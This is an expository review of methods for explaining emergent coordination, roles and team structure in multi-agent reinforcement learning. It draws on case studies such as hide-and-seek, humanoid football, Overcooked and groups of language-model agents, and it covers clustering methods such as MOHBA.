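# Explaining emergent coordination and team structure in multi-agent reinforcement learning

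## Learned teams and what there is to explain

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and each agent's results depend on what the others do. Groups trained this way often divide work, form teams or move as a swarm, although nobody programmed them to. A group's reward is easy to measure, but it is much harder to establish which agent did what and which parts of their coordination mattered. Researchers have developed various methods for working this out from agents that have already finished training.

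*R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) uses a running example in which two drones face two burning buildings. The drones share a single reward for putting out fires. The sensible plan is to send one drone to each building, but the rules of the task don't require this, so if the drones do split up, the split is a result of training.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sets out the usual formal model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The *state* is the full condition of the world at one moment, here where both drones are and how far each fire has spread. Each drone gets only an *observation*, the part of the state that its own sensors detect, and picks an *action*, such as flying left or spraying water. The two actions together move the world to a new state and produce the *shared reward*, a single number for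 the whole group. A *policy* is one agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, and the *joint policy* is the set of all agents' policies. An *episode* is one run of the task, and a *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in it.

In symbols, the joint policy is a product:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h})=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$$

where $h_i$ is agent $i$'s history of its own observations and actions. The product form means that once the histories are fixed, the drones choose independently. If their actions nonetheless fit together, the fit has to come from what each has observed, or from policies that training has already matched to each other.

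Policies are also large. An agent with five possible observations can encounter $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, different observation histories over ten steps, and its policy has to specify what to do after each one. In practice, a neural network represents the policy in place of a lookup table, and nobody can work out the policy by reading the network's weights.

### What counts as a separate agent

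The answer depends partly on how the designers trained the group. In centralised training and execution, one controller receives every agent's information and chooses every agent's action, so the "agents" are closer to parts of a single agent. In decentralised training and execution, each agent learns alone and treats the others as part of its environment. The most common arrangement, according to Amato, is *centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE), which lies between these two. The training program may use information that no agent will have during execution, such as the full state or the other agents' policies, but each trained agent acts only on its own observations.

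Many CTDE methods use a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation and so steers the updates to the policies. A centralised critic can take in all the agents' actions at once. COMA, an influential method of this type, compares agent $i$'s action with the actions it might have taken instead, while holding its teammates' actions fixed:

$$A_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})-\sum_{a'_i}\pi_i(a'_i\mid h_i)\,Q(\mathbf{h},a'_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

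Here $Q$ is the critic's estimate and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ is the teammates' actions. A positive value means that the drone's choice was better than its average choice, given what the other drone was doing. Training therefore already includes a form of individual credit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers remove or ignore the critic at execution.

Explaining a learned team means explaining a set of policies with partial views. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that each policy governs only local behaviour, possibly without information about the other agents' actions. That makes it hard to infer cooperation, or even the order of tasks, from raw trajectories.

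*Parameter sharing*, the use of one neural network for several agents, blurs the boundary between agents further. The agents then differ only in what they observe and in any identity label they receive. Every agent's experience updates the same network, which speeds up learning. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses a single network with one hidden layer of 96 units for a whole population, and each update mixes signals from all the agents. But if both drones start with the same view and the shared policy is deterministic, they get the same action and head for the same fire.

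Designers can break the tie by adding an identity label to each agent's input. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, does this to permit different roles in a grid world where all agents must reach one goal. With labels, groups coordinated in small, sparse grids and failed in large or crowded ones. Without labels, success no longer varied with crowding and no coordinated regime appeared. This is one environment with a single goal, and unlabelled agents still stand on different squares, so the result hardly makes labels a general requirement. (Yamaguchi also calls the learners "independent", although they share a network and a store of experience, which makes the training centralised by Amato's classification. The word alone tells a reader little.)

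The same issue arises with groups of language models. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the permissive view that different prompts are enough to make different agents, because the prompts act as different observations. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a collective reward trains one policy to assign copies of itself to complementary roles. On software tasks, training cut the share of building roles by 25.8 percentage points and raised the shares of lead and verification roles by 11.5 and 13.5 points.

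"Agent" can mean a body in the environment, a stream of observations and actions, or a network. Two drones that share parameters have two bodies and two streams but one network, so changing one unit in that network can change how both drones behave.

### Coordination, roles, teams and swarms

Definitions of coordination vary by field. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025) quotes one definition as "managing dependencies between activities". *Emergent coordination* is dependence between agents' actions that serves a result and that the agents learned rather than were programmed to have. Agents can behave differently without coordinating. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), two language-model agents played the cooking game Overcooked. One agent used about 69% of its choices to load onions and also covered every later stage, while its partner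 waited on 72% of its choices. The two never handed an item over. Training made their behaviour sharply different, but there is no sign that either agent's work depended on the other's.

The meaning of "emergent" is also disputed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies the word to behaviours that a complex entity exhibits but none of its parts exhibits when viewed individually. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) makes the stronger claim that such behaviours cannot be ascribed to any individual agent. Taken literally, this would make much of the research futile, since a good part of it tries to trace group behaviour to particular agents. Under the weaker definition, it is still reasonable to ask what each drone contributes to "one drone per fire", even though no single drone can exhibit that behaviour.

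A *role* is a lasting, though not necessarily permanent, pattern of behaviour that sets one agent's part in the task apart from another's. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) calls it a "comprehensive pattern of behavior", often specialised in some tasks. Goel and colleagues formalise it as a hidden variable that changes over time and depends on the agent's history of observations and actions. In *ROMA*'s StarCraft battles, the learned roles reflected the units' positions at the first step but their remaining health by the eighth.

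The Cleanup game, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, is a clearer example. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* gave each of seven agents its own adapter (a small set of trained weights on top of a language model) but no role labels. Three agents ended up eating about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one barely moved.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of test environments, uses "role" differently. The environment assigns each player a role that fixes what it can observe and do. Such a role is an input to training, so recovering it afterwards would explain very little.

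Here, a *team* is a subset of agents whose actions depend on one another more than on other agents' actions; its members may have different roles. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) formally defines teams as disjoint subsets of agents that each receive a joint reward. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) uses "team identification" to mean grouping agents with similar roles or policies. In Cleanup, grouping by similarity separates the apple-eaters from the cleaners, while grouping by dependence puts an eater with the cleaners whose work makes its apples grow.

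*Swarm-level behaviour* is a property of the group's overall arrangement or motion, such as flocking or clustering. *Reinforcement Learning for Active Matter* (2025) describes how such patterns arise from local interactions without central control. Some of them have simple measures. In *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents* (2020), agents move clockwise or anticlockwise in search of food, and the measure of alignment is

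$$\phi=\frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nu_i\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $\nu_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to agent $i$'s direction. If all face the same way, $\phi$ is 1; an even split gives 0. (A lone agent trivially scores 1, so the number is informative only for a group.) Agents that had to reach distant food learned to align strongly, while agents with food nearby did not. A high $\phi$ is still weak evidence of coordination by itself, because agents that all head for the same place while ignoring one another can align too.

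### Describing a group and finding causes

What a group does is a separate question from which components, whether whole agents or parts of their networks, bring it about. For example, "three agents clean and three eat" describes the group's behavior but is compatible with several mechanisms. The cleaners may respond to the state of the river, respond to the eaters, or follow fixed habits that happen to work well with these particular partners. All of these could produce the same apple counts, and the difference would show only if somebody swapped a partner or dirtied the river. Total reward isn't enough to answer either question, since groups with equal reward can behave quite differently.

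*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) examines whether a set of agents is a collective or merely an aggregate. Finding that it is a collective goes beyond description by establishing that the combination of agents matters, but it does not identify which agents or mechanisms are responsible.

### Explaining afterwards or building it in

A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a policy produced after training, without changing the policy's design. The alternative is a policy that people can read from the start, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses this distinction to classify more than 250 papers. It also sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of interactions or one action. A group of agents also has features to explain that a single agent lacks, such as a division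 of labour.

Chen and colleagues train decision trees to imitate networks that have already learned the task. Such a tree is readable, but it is a different policy from the network, so its value as an explanation depends on its *fidelity*, or how closely it matches what the network does. Fidelity is harder to achieve in groups. When every agent's tree runs at once, each tree interacts with imperfect copies of its original partners, and one tree's mistakes can push the others into situations the original group seldom reached. Training trees directly avoids the copying, but Chen and colleagues report that training is then less stable and the trees perform worse.

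Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, combines the approaches differently. Each policy passes its decisions through a layer of human-readable concepts, such as a teammate's orientation. After training, Grupen overwrites individual concepts and measures how far the team's performance drops. This method requires control over the policies' design, which an analyst studying an existing group lacks. Partly for this reason, Poupart and colleagues favour explaining trained networks directly.

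### Test environments and kinds of evidence

A few environments recur in this research. The Melting Pot suite contains versions of the first four below. Some environments use a shared reward, but in Harvest and Cleanup each agent collects its own, which gives it a reason to let others do the work that would reduce its own reward.

- Predator-prey: several pursuers chase prey that may be faster than any of them, so they have to trap it together.
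- Harvest: agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when few remain nearby, so greedy picking ruins the orchard for everyone.
- Cleanup: apples grow faster when a nearby river is clean, but an agent must leave the orchard to clean it.
- Overcooked: cooks prepare dishes in a cramped kitchen; in one layout from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), an impassable counter prevents either cook from finishing alone.
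- StarCraft micromanagement: each agent controls one unit in a battle against an enemy force.
- Hide-and-seek: hiders and seekers compete in a simulated space with boxes and ramps that they can move.
- Diplomacy: players representing European powers negotiate, then reveal their moves simultaneously, so alliances form and break.

Different kinds of evidence reveal different things about such groups. For Cleanup, watching episodes shows what happened and suggests hypotheses about why. Clustering the recorded trajectories shows which agents behave alike, and so how many roles there seem to be. A summary of the strategy describes who does which task and in what order, and a test on human readers can establish whether the summary helps them understand the group better. Statistical measures help determine whether the agents' actions depend on one another at all, and whether the relevant information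 is in single agents or only in their combination.

Inspecting the networks shows what information a policy carries and where, for example whether a cleaner's network encodes the position of the nearest eater. Testing whether the cleaner's behaviour depends on that information requires interventions. Changing one agent's action tests its influence on the others. Removing an agent measures what it added, although the result depends on the *exclusion rule*, the choice of what an absent agent does instead (nothing, random actions, or another agent's actions). Replaying an episode with one thing changed gives a *counterfactual*, such as what would have happened to the apples if one cleaner had stayed in the orchard.

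## Case studies of trained teams

The most direct way to find out what a trained team does is to watch it. Researchers record episodes at intervals during training and count events chosen in advance, such as passes or locked boxes. The counts show how often each event happens and when in training it began.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step the hiders receive +1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. Neither team is rewarded for touching boxes or ramps. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%,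 the seekers cannot move and neither team receives any reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

Over several hundred million episodes, six strategies appeared in this order:

1. The hiders run away and the seekers chase them.
2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers move ramps up to the shelter and jump in.
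4. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter ("box surfing").
6. The hiders lock all the boxes before they build.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, but box surfing followed. It works because a quirk in the simulation lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box, and the box moves too if the agent is gripping it. A counter to this would have been hard to plan. The team tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, both during preparation and afterwards. Shelter-building clearly increased movement and locking during preparation. Box surfing only slightly increased box movement later in the episode, a change that would be hard to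 interpret without seeing the recordings.

Reward is even less informative here, since the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to defend against surfing. Baker and colleagues note that the movement counts also have limits. For example, total movement does not show direction, and good statistics become harder to design as environments grow. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) later separated trained hide-and-seek policies automatically, using only recorded behaviour. The same sequence of strategies appeared across three training runs, but it depended on a varied environment. With less randomisation, fewer stages appeared, and some hiders learned to run away while carrying boxes as shields.

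The evidence for teamwork is weaker than the evidence for the strategies. Hiders often fetched one box each. During preparation, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues interpret this as an efficient division of labour. But two hiders who ignored each other would also lock more boxes than one, unless they kept going for the same box. To show that a hider takes its teammate into account, researchers would have to move the teammate and check whether the hider's behaviour changes.

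### Humanoid football

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) made that kind of change and also counted events. Their players are simulated human bodies with 56 controllable joints, and they play two against two. Before playing matches, they learned to move by imitating human motion-capture recordings and practised four drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. In matches, both members of a team receive a reward when it scores, plus smaller rewards for moving towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the goal. None of the smaller rewards directly encourages teamwork. Each team consists of two copies of one policy, which act independently.

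The measures came from matches against 13 opponents that took no part in training. Some of them are close to what a football analyst would use:

| Measure | Definition | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Share of time steps at which exactly one teammate is within 2 m of the ball | Above 0.85 |
| Pass frequency | Share of ball touches that are passes of at least 5 m | 6% |
| Pass range | Share of passes that travel at least 10 m | About 40% |

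During roughly the first 24 hours of training (1.5 billion simulation steps), the players became faster and better at keeping possession, but their division of labour got worse because both teammates crowded around the ball. After that, the division of labour improved and passes became longer and more frequent. By the end of training, at 80 billion steps, one player usually went for the ball while the other often moved up the pitch.

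A division of labour of 0.85 sounds like good teamwork, but a team would also score well if one player chased the ball and the other lay on the grass. Liu and colleagues therefore measured how much each player's behaviour depends on where things are. They took a game state, moved one object $b$ (the ball, the teammate or an opponent) to a random position, and compared the player's action probabilities before and after:

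$$\mathrm{CPD}(\pi,b)=\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_{b'})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_b)\big)\right]$$

Here $s_b$ is the original state, $s_{b'}$ is the same state with the object moved, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are (zero if they are identical). After about five hours of training, moving the ball changed a player's behaviour 40 times as much as moving its teammate did. By the end of training the ratio was below 5, and the teammate's effect had grown considerably. So the players respond to each other's positions, at least on the first step of a game, where Liu and colleagues took the measurement.

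To test whether players respond usefully to a teammate, rather than just respond, the researchers set up a five-second game in which one player starts with the ball deep in its own half and its teammate waits on the left or right wing, at random. A player who ignored the teammate would kick towards the correct side about half the time. Players did so less than 50% of the time early in training and 60% of the time at the end. The improvement is real but modest, and it suggests less passing skill than the match statistics do.

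### Teams that nobody assigned

Designers assigned the teams in hide-and-seek, humanoid football and capture-the-flag. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) asked whether agents could form teams by themselves in games where each plays for its own reward. Agents trained selfishly in such games usually learn not to cooperate.

Baker's method changes the rewards during training. In each episode the program splits the agents into random groups, and the members of a group share their rewards in random proportions. A matrix $T$ records these proportions. Agents don't see $T$ itself. Agent $k$ sees a noisy version,

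$$\tilde T^{k}_{ij}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(T_{ij},\Sigma^{k}_{ij}\big),$$

where $\Sigma^k_{ij}$ sets how uncertain agent $k$ is about the relationship between $i$ and $j$. Each agent has its own level of uncertainty, so it often cannot tell who is on its side and has a reason to watch how the others behave. For testing, Baker removes both the sharing and the noise, so that every agent is playing purely for itself.

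One test was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get nothing, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator loses 2. Selfishly trained agents ended up always defecting, whereas agents trained with Baker's method cooperated with copies of themselves. In those games, the agents could have been reciprocating or simply cooperating with everyone, so Baker also paired them with two scripted partners, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The agents defected more against the defector. This is good evidence that they respond to their partner's behaviour, since nothing else differs between the two conditions.

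In a three-player version, the agent under test watched the scripted player's games with another player and played against it only in the last round. The agent still defected much more often against the defector than against the cooperator. Agents tracked reputations over a longer series of games less reliably, and only when training included many games against older versions of the policies.

To study teams, Baker invented a game called Prisoner's Buddy. In each round, every player picks another player or sits out. Two players who pick each other get 2 each. If a player picks someone who doesn't pick them back, the picker loses 2 and the other player gets 1. With five players, selfishly trained agents formed no pairs and earned nothing, while agents trained with Baker's method formed pairs that often lasted almost the whole episode. Because the choices are explicit, counting pairs takes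 little interpretation.

Oasis is a physical simulation in which three agents need food, there is only enough for two, and they can attack one another. Since the agents have no way to declare an alliance, Baker inferred alliances from who died. Deaths were spread fairly evenly among selfishly trained agents, but when agents were trained with high uncertainty about their relationships, up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent. Baker takes this as a sign that the other two had joined forces. Deaths could also become lopsided without an alliance, because an agent that dies returns 100 steps later at the edge of the play area, where one early defeat might lead to another. The selfish agents played under the same rule and their deaths were not concentrated on one agent, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

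The agents that formed their own teams also didn't learn to cooperate as well as this environment allowed. When Baker trained agents in fixed teams of two against one, the pair controlled the food consistently and earned more.

### Running the agents alone

A group can earn a high reward without teamwork, and *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) includes a simple test for this. Its agents are language models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each chooses from the currently possible actions, such as "clean dirt" or "place held item in pot", and an ordinary program computes the individual movements. All the agents in a game train on the same team reward.

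In Cleanup this produced the three eaters, three cleaners and one near-idle helper described earlier. Maps of where the agents spent their time match this split, with the eaters in the orchard and the cleaners along the river. When the seven agents shared one set of trained weights, they all behaved alike and the team collected about 0.1 apples per episode, against about 93 with separate weights. The specialisation therefore seems to matter, but the researchers checked the roles in only one training run, and the apple counts are hard to reconcile. Three eaters with 57 to 60 apples each would collect about 175 in total, nearly double the reported team average, and the paper does not explain the difference.

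The test comes from an Overcooked layout called Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has a separate half of the kitchen with access to everything needed to make soup. The trained pair delivered 6.8 soups per episode on average, compared with 0.2 before training. The higher score alone doesn't show that the cooks learned to work together. As described earlier, one cook mostly waited and there were no hand-offs. When each cook ran alone in the same kitchen, one delivered four soups and the other two, so each had learned the whole job and neither needed a partner.

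The solo run settles that point because it removes the partner, which observing the pair cannot do. The second cook probably still contributed something, since the pair delivered more than the better cook did alone. Both cooks can reach the same pots, so one may have added onions to a soup that the other finished, and a count of counter hand-offs would not include that.

In a second layout, Forced Coordination, one half of the kitchen has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window, so no cook can deliver a soup alone. Cooks trained there delivered 7.57 soups per episode together and none when placed alone. The walls guarantee the zero, so it only confirms that the layout works as intended. Every delivery requires one cook to pass ingredients across to the other, so the 7.57 soups show that the cooks were handing off ingredients. The same training method therefore produced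 cooperation when cooperation was the only way to score.

Even these hand-offs leave some doubt about how the cooks coordinate. The walls, not training, determined which cook would supply the ingredients. That cook might also put onions on the counter at a steady pace regardless of what its partner is doing. The soup would then depend on both cooks, even though only one was reacting to the other.

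Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, replace the count of hand-offs with a more general one. They describe each action by the facts that must hold before it (its preconditions) and the facts that it makes true (its effects). An action $a_j$ by one cook and a later action $a_i$ by the other are interdependent if

$$\mathrm{add}(a_j)\subseteq\mathrm{pre}(a_i),$$

meaning that what the first action makes true is something the second one requires. The pair of actions counts as constructive if the object involved ends up in a finished dish and the cooks aren't just passing it back and forth. This takes more work than counting hand-offs, because somebody has to write down the relevant facts for each game.

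Biswas and colleagues applied the measure to agents from four existing training methods. In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, two kinds of agent each earned a reward of 120 when paired with a copy of themselves, but one pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and the other 1.82. They also paired the agents with human players. Reward and constructive interdependence were strongly correlated (r = 0.81) where the layout forced cooperation, but barely correlated (r = 0.19) where cooperation was optional.

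Another experiment, like Baker's, used a scripted partner to test directly whether agents respond to what their partner does. The partner was a cook that kept placing onions on the counter for the agent to cook. Agents from two of the methods ignored about 76% and 89% of these onions, and agents from the other two ignored all of them.

Reward can also understate an improvement. In the small-language-model study's version of Harvest, training raised the apples collected only moderately, from about 77 to 98. But before training, the agents destroyed all six apple patches by about step 200. After training, about 2.5 patches survived to the end at step 400, and typically two agents harvested while the rest waited. The researchers found this only because they counted surviving patches as well as apples.

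### Groups of language-model agents

Events are harder to define when agents write messages and computer programs. In *Avalon-M1*, one agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. Besides the shift towards lead and verification roles already described, the share of runs in which an agent reviewed a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67% over training. The share of opening plans that divided a program by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder supported by testers and reviewers rose from 22% to 49%. Another language model labelled the reviews and plans, so these trends depend partly on its judgement. A human audit confirmed 95% of its plan labels.

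Judging by the activity logs, the lead was the main builder, whose work everybody else followed, rather than a manager. Leads spent only 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, against 31% for the other specialists, and did about twice as much production work. The specialists read the lead's log 15 times as often as a peer's. The choice of category matters a lot here, because classifying roles by title alone would have suggested a growing layer of managers.

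The paper illustrates the change with two organisation charts, each from the highest-scoring eight-hire team in its batch. Because the charts were selected by score, they only show what a hierarchy looks like. The counts across thousands of runs are the evidence that hierarchies became common. A single agent that could generate as much text as a whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the organisation's advantage, so hierarchies do not account for most of the improvement in results.

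Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of Claude agents that, unlike all the agents above, were not trained together for these tasks. They are copies of finished models, each given instructions, a computer and, in most of the experiments, a way to communicate. Copies of one model differ only in their context and tools. Any cooperation comes from the model's general training and the instructions. The experiments are therefore evidence about how such models behave in groups, but they provide little evidence about what joint training produces.

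In one experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They found 266 while generating 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model produces), whereas agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million. Much of this difference came from the forum agents' freedom to search more widely rather than from coordination. About half of the 266 flaws were outside the directories that the independent agents had to search, and inside those directories the two approaches used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

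Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours writing a computer game, and recorded how many of their proposed changes were accepted into the shared program. Agents using the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did badly, and got much worse as the groups grew. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had most of their changes accepted, but this was weak evidence of good coordination because they avoided conflicts by hardly working on the same files. Anthropic found this by also measuring the share of each file that other agents had written. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high acceptance rate with substantial shared work.

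Similar behaviour does not prove that agents are coordinating. When 30 agents started on the game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They were copies of one model in the same situation, which is enough to explain the match. Trained agents that share parameters may also behave alike without coordinating.

In another test, groups of four had to choose between two options. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were spread among individual members. Groups of the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. The models could therefore work out the answer, but the groups either failed to share the facts or gave them too little weight.

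## Finding roles and teams by clustering recorded behaviour

Clustering lets researchers look for patterns in behaviour without choosing beforehand which events to count, such as passes or locked boxes. A program turns each recording into a list of numbers and clusters recordings with similar numbers. A person then looks at what the recordings in each cluster have in common. The clusters may correspond to roles if each recording follows one agent, or to joint strategies if each follows the whole group of agents.

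Researchers still have to choose what to measure and how many groups to look for, and both choices can considerably change the groups found.

### Roles from one-second clips

Silva and Chernova (2019), in *Unsupervised Role Discovery Using Temporal Observations of Agents*, clustered recordings of a football match and of StarCraft games. The footballers were people, eight on each side, and the StarCraft games came from an archive of replays, so neither dataset involves a team trained by reinforcement learning. The method needs only recordings, though, and would work in the same way on trained agents. For the football match it has five steps:

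1. Describe each player at each moment by five features: the distances to their own goal, the opponents' goal and the ball, and the numbers of teammates and opponents within 10 metres. Silva and Chernova left out the player's coordinates, so that the program wouldn't simply sort players by their place on the pitch.
2. Cut the recording into one-second clips, 5,700 in all.
3. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each clip into a few numbers (eight in the best version) and then rebuilds the clip from them.
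4. Group the compressed clips by *k-means*. This algorithm places $k$ centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing.
5. Adjust the compression and the centres together so that the groups become more distinct.

Somebody still has to choose $k$. Silva and Chernova tried values from 2 to 10 and scored each with the Davies–Bouldin index:

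$$\mathrm{DB}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{a=1}^{k}\max_{b\neq a}\frac{S_a+S_b}{M_{ab}}$$

Here $S_a$ is the average distance from the points in cluster $a$ to its centre, and $M_{ab}$ is the distance between the centres of clusters $a$ and $b$. A low score means the clusters are tight and far apart. Scores from different autoencoders are not comparable, because each autoencoder has its own distance scale.

The same match produced two, four, five or seven roles, depending on how the program encoded the clips. Without compression there were two, which amounted to "in my half" and "in my opponent's half". An autoencoder that processes the frames in order gave four, which Silva and Chernova named attacker, defender, midfielder and defensive midfielder after watching the clips. A simpler autoencoder gave five or seven, and players often switched rapidly between roles while apparently doing the same thing.

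They preferred the four-role version, partly because of its *continuity*, the share of time steps at which a player keeps the same role. It scored 71% to 77%, against 57% to 69% for the five- and seven-role versions. But the two-role versions scored 87% to 89%, and a single role for everybody would score 100%. The better reason to prefer four roles is that they resemble the roles in real football. An analyst studying a new game with unfamiliar strategies would have much less to compare the roles with.

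The StarCraft data allowed a more objective check. The share of an army in each role predicted the winner better than the full set of features did, so the roles contain useful information about the game. Some of that advantage may come from having fewer inputs, since Silva and Chernova suspect that noise in the full set made the classifier less accurate.

This method analyses each agent separately. The features include how many teammates are nearby, but not which ones or what they are doing, so the method cannot identify a joint plan.

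### Joint and individual behaviour together

Omidshafiei and colleagues designed the Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer (MOHBA) to describe the group and its members at the same time. It uses recorded states and actions, and doesn't need rewards, access to the agents' networks, or a record of which policy produced which trajectory.

MOHBA represents behaviour with latent variables, short lists of numbers that it infers from the recordings. The joint latent variable $z_\omega$ describes what the whole group does in an episode, and each agent $i$ has a local latent variable $z_\alpha^i$. For the two firefighting drones, $z_\omega$ might correspond to "one drone per fire" and one drone's $z_\alpha^i$ to "takes the left building".

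One network, the joint encoder, computes $z_\omega$ from a complete trajectory $\tau$, and another computes each $z_\alpha^i$ from the same trajectory. A *reconstructed policy* for each agent then predicts its actions from the state and its own $z_\alpha^i$. Training adjusts all these networks to maximise

$$
\begin{aligned}
J={}&\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,i}\log \pi^i(a_t^i\mid s_t,z_\alpha^i)\Big]\\
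&-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_\alpha^i\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z_\alpha^i\mid z_\omega)\big)\Big]\\
&-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_\omega\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z_\omega)\big)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $q$ is what an encoder infers from the trajectory, $p$ is what the model expects before it has the trajectory, and $\beta$ is a small weight.

- The first line is high when the reconstructed policies give high probability to the actions that the agents really took. This forces the local variables to contain information about behaviour.
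- The second line penalises local variables that are hard to predict from the joint one, and so ties each agent's behaviour to the group's.
- The third line keeps the joint variables close to a mixture of eight bell-shaped distributions, which encourages them to form distinct clusters.

The first test was a game in which three agents start at the centre of a map and each earns reward by climbing any of three hills. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained 50 separate groups and recorded 25,000 trajectories over the course of training. Two of the groups ended with similar rewards but had settled on different hills. Their joint variables were far apart, and the local variables showed that agent 1 behaved the same way in both groups but agents 0 and 2 did not.

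That is more than the reward curves could show. But any agent in this game can climb any hill alone, so a cluster of similar joint behaviour does not mean the agents were coordinating.

The second game does require coordination. Two agents earn reward when both are in region A, or when one is in A and the other in B, but not when both are in B. Each agent had learned two behaviours, going to A and going to B, so four combinations were possible. MOHBA found three joint clusters, and the missing combination was the unrewarded one, in which both agents go to B.

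Across the 50 training runs, the agents' choices depended on each other, since whenever one went to B, the other went to A. But fixed habits that happened to suit the partner would form the same three clusters, so the clusters don't show that either agent was reacting to the other during an episode.

MOHBA can also show which agent is behind a change during training. In one run of this game, the pair kept switching between two joint strategies. The local variables showed that agent 0 had settled on one behaviour and that agent 1 kept changing. In another test, four agents each controlled one leg of a simulated ant. One cluster with middling rewards contained ants that moved one leg reasonably well and kept the other three still.

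### How good are the clusters?

Omidshafiei and colleagues compared MOHBA with two simpler methods. One was an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step, which they trained to predict the agents' next actions. The other was a "flat" version of MOHBA with a joint variable but no local ones. Lower values are better in both columns for each game.

| Method | Hill-climbing: action-prediction loss | Hill-climbing: spread within clusters | Coordination game: action-prediction loss | Coordination game: spread within clusters |
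|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.8 | 0.47 | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| Flat version | 6.9 | 0.18 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| MOHBA | 1.3 | 0.17 | 2.4 | 0.16 |

MOHBA reproduces the agents' actions much better than the flat version does, but its clusters are no tighter, and the flat version also separated the three strategies in the coordination game. The local variables are therefore useful for connecting the group's behaviour to individual agents, but are probably unnecessary if the only goal is to sort episodes by joint strategy. Some of MOHBA's advantage in predicting actions may also come from its greater capacity, because it has a separate set of numbers for each agent, while the flat version has one set for all agents.

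The researchers also tested how much information the joint variable $z_\omega$ retains. They divided the hill-climbing episodes into five equal classes by how spread out the agents were at the end, then trained a small network to predict the class from $z_\omega$. The network was right 54% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the variable clearly contains information about spread. But anyone with the recording could calculate the spread exactly. Since $z_\omega$ loses this much information about such a basic property, it may also lose information about subtler ones.

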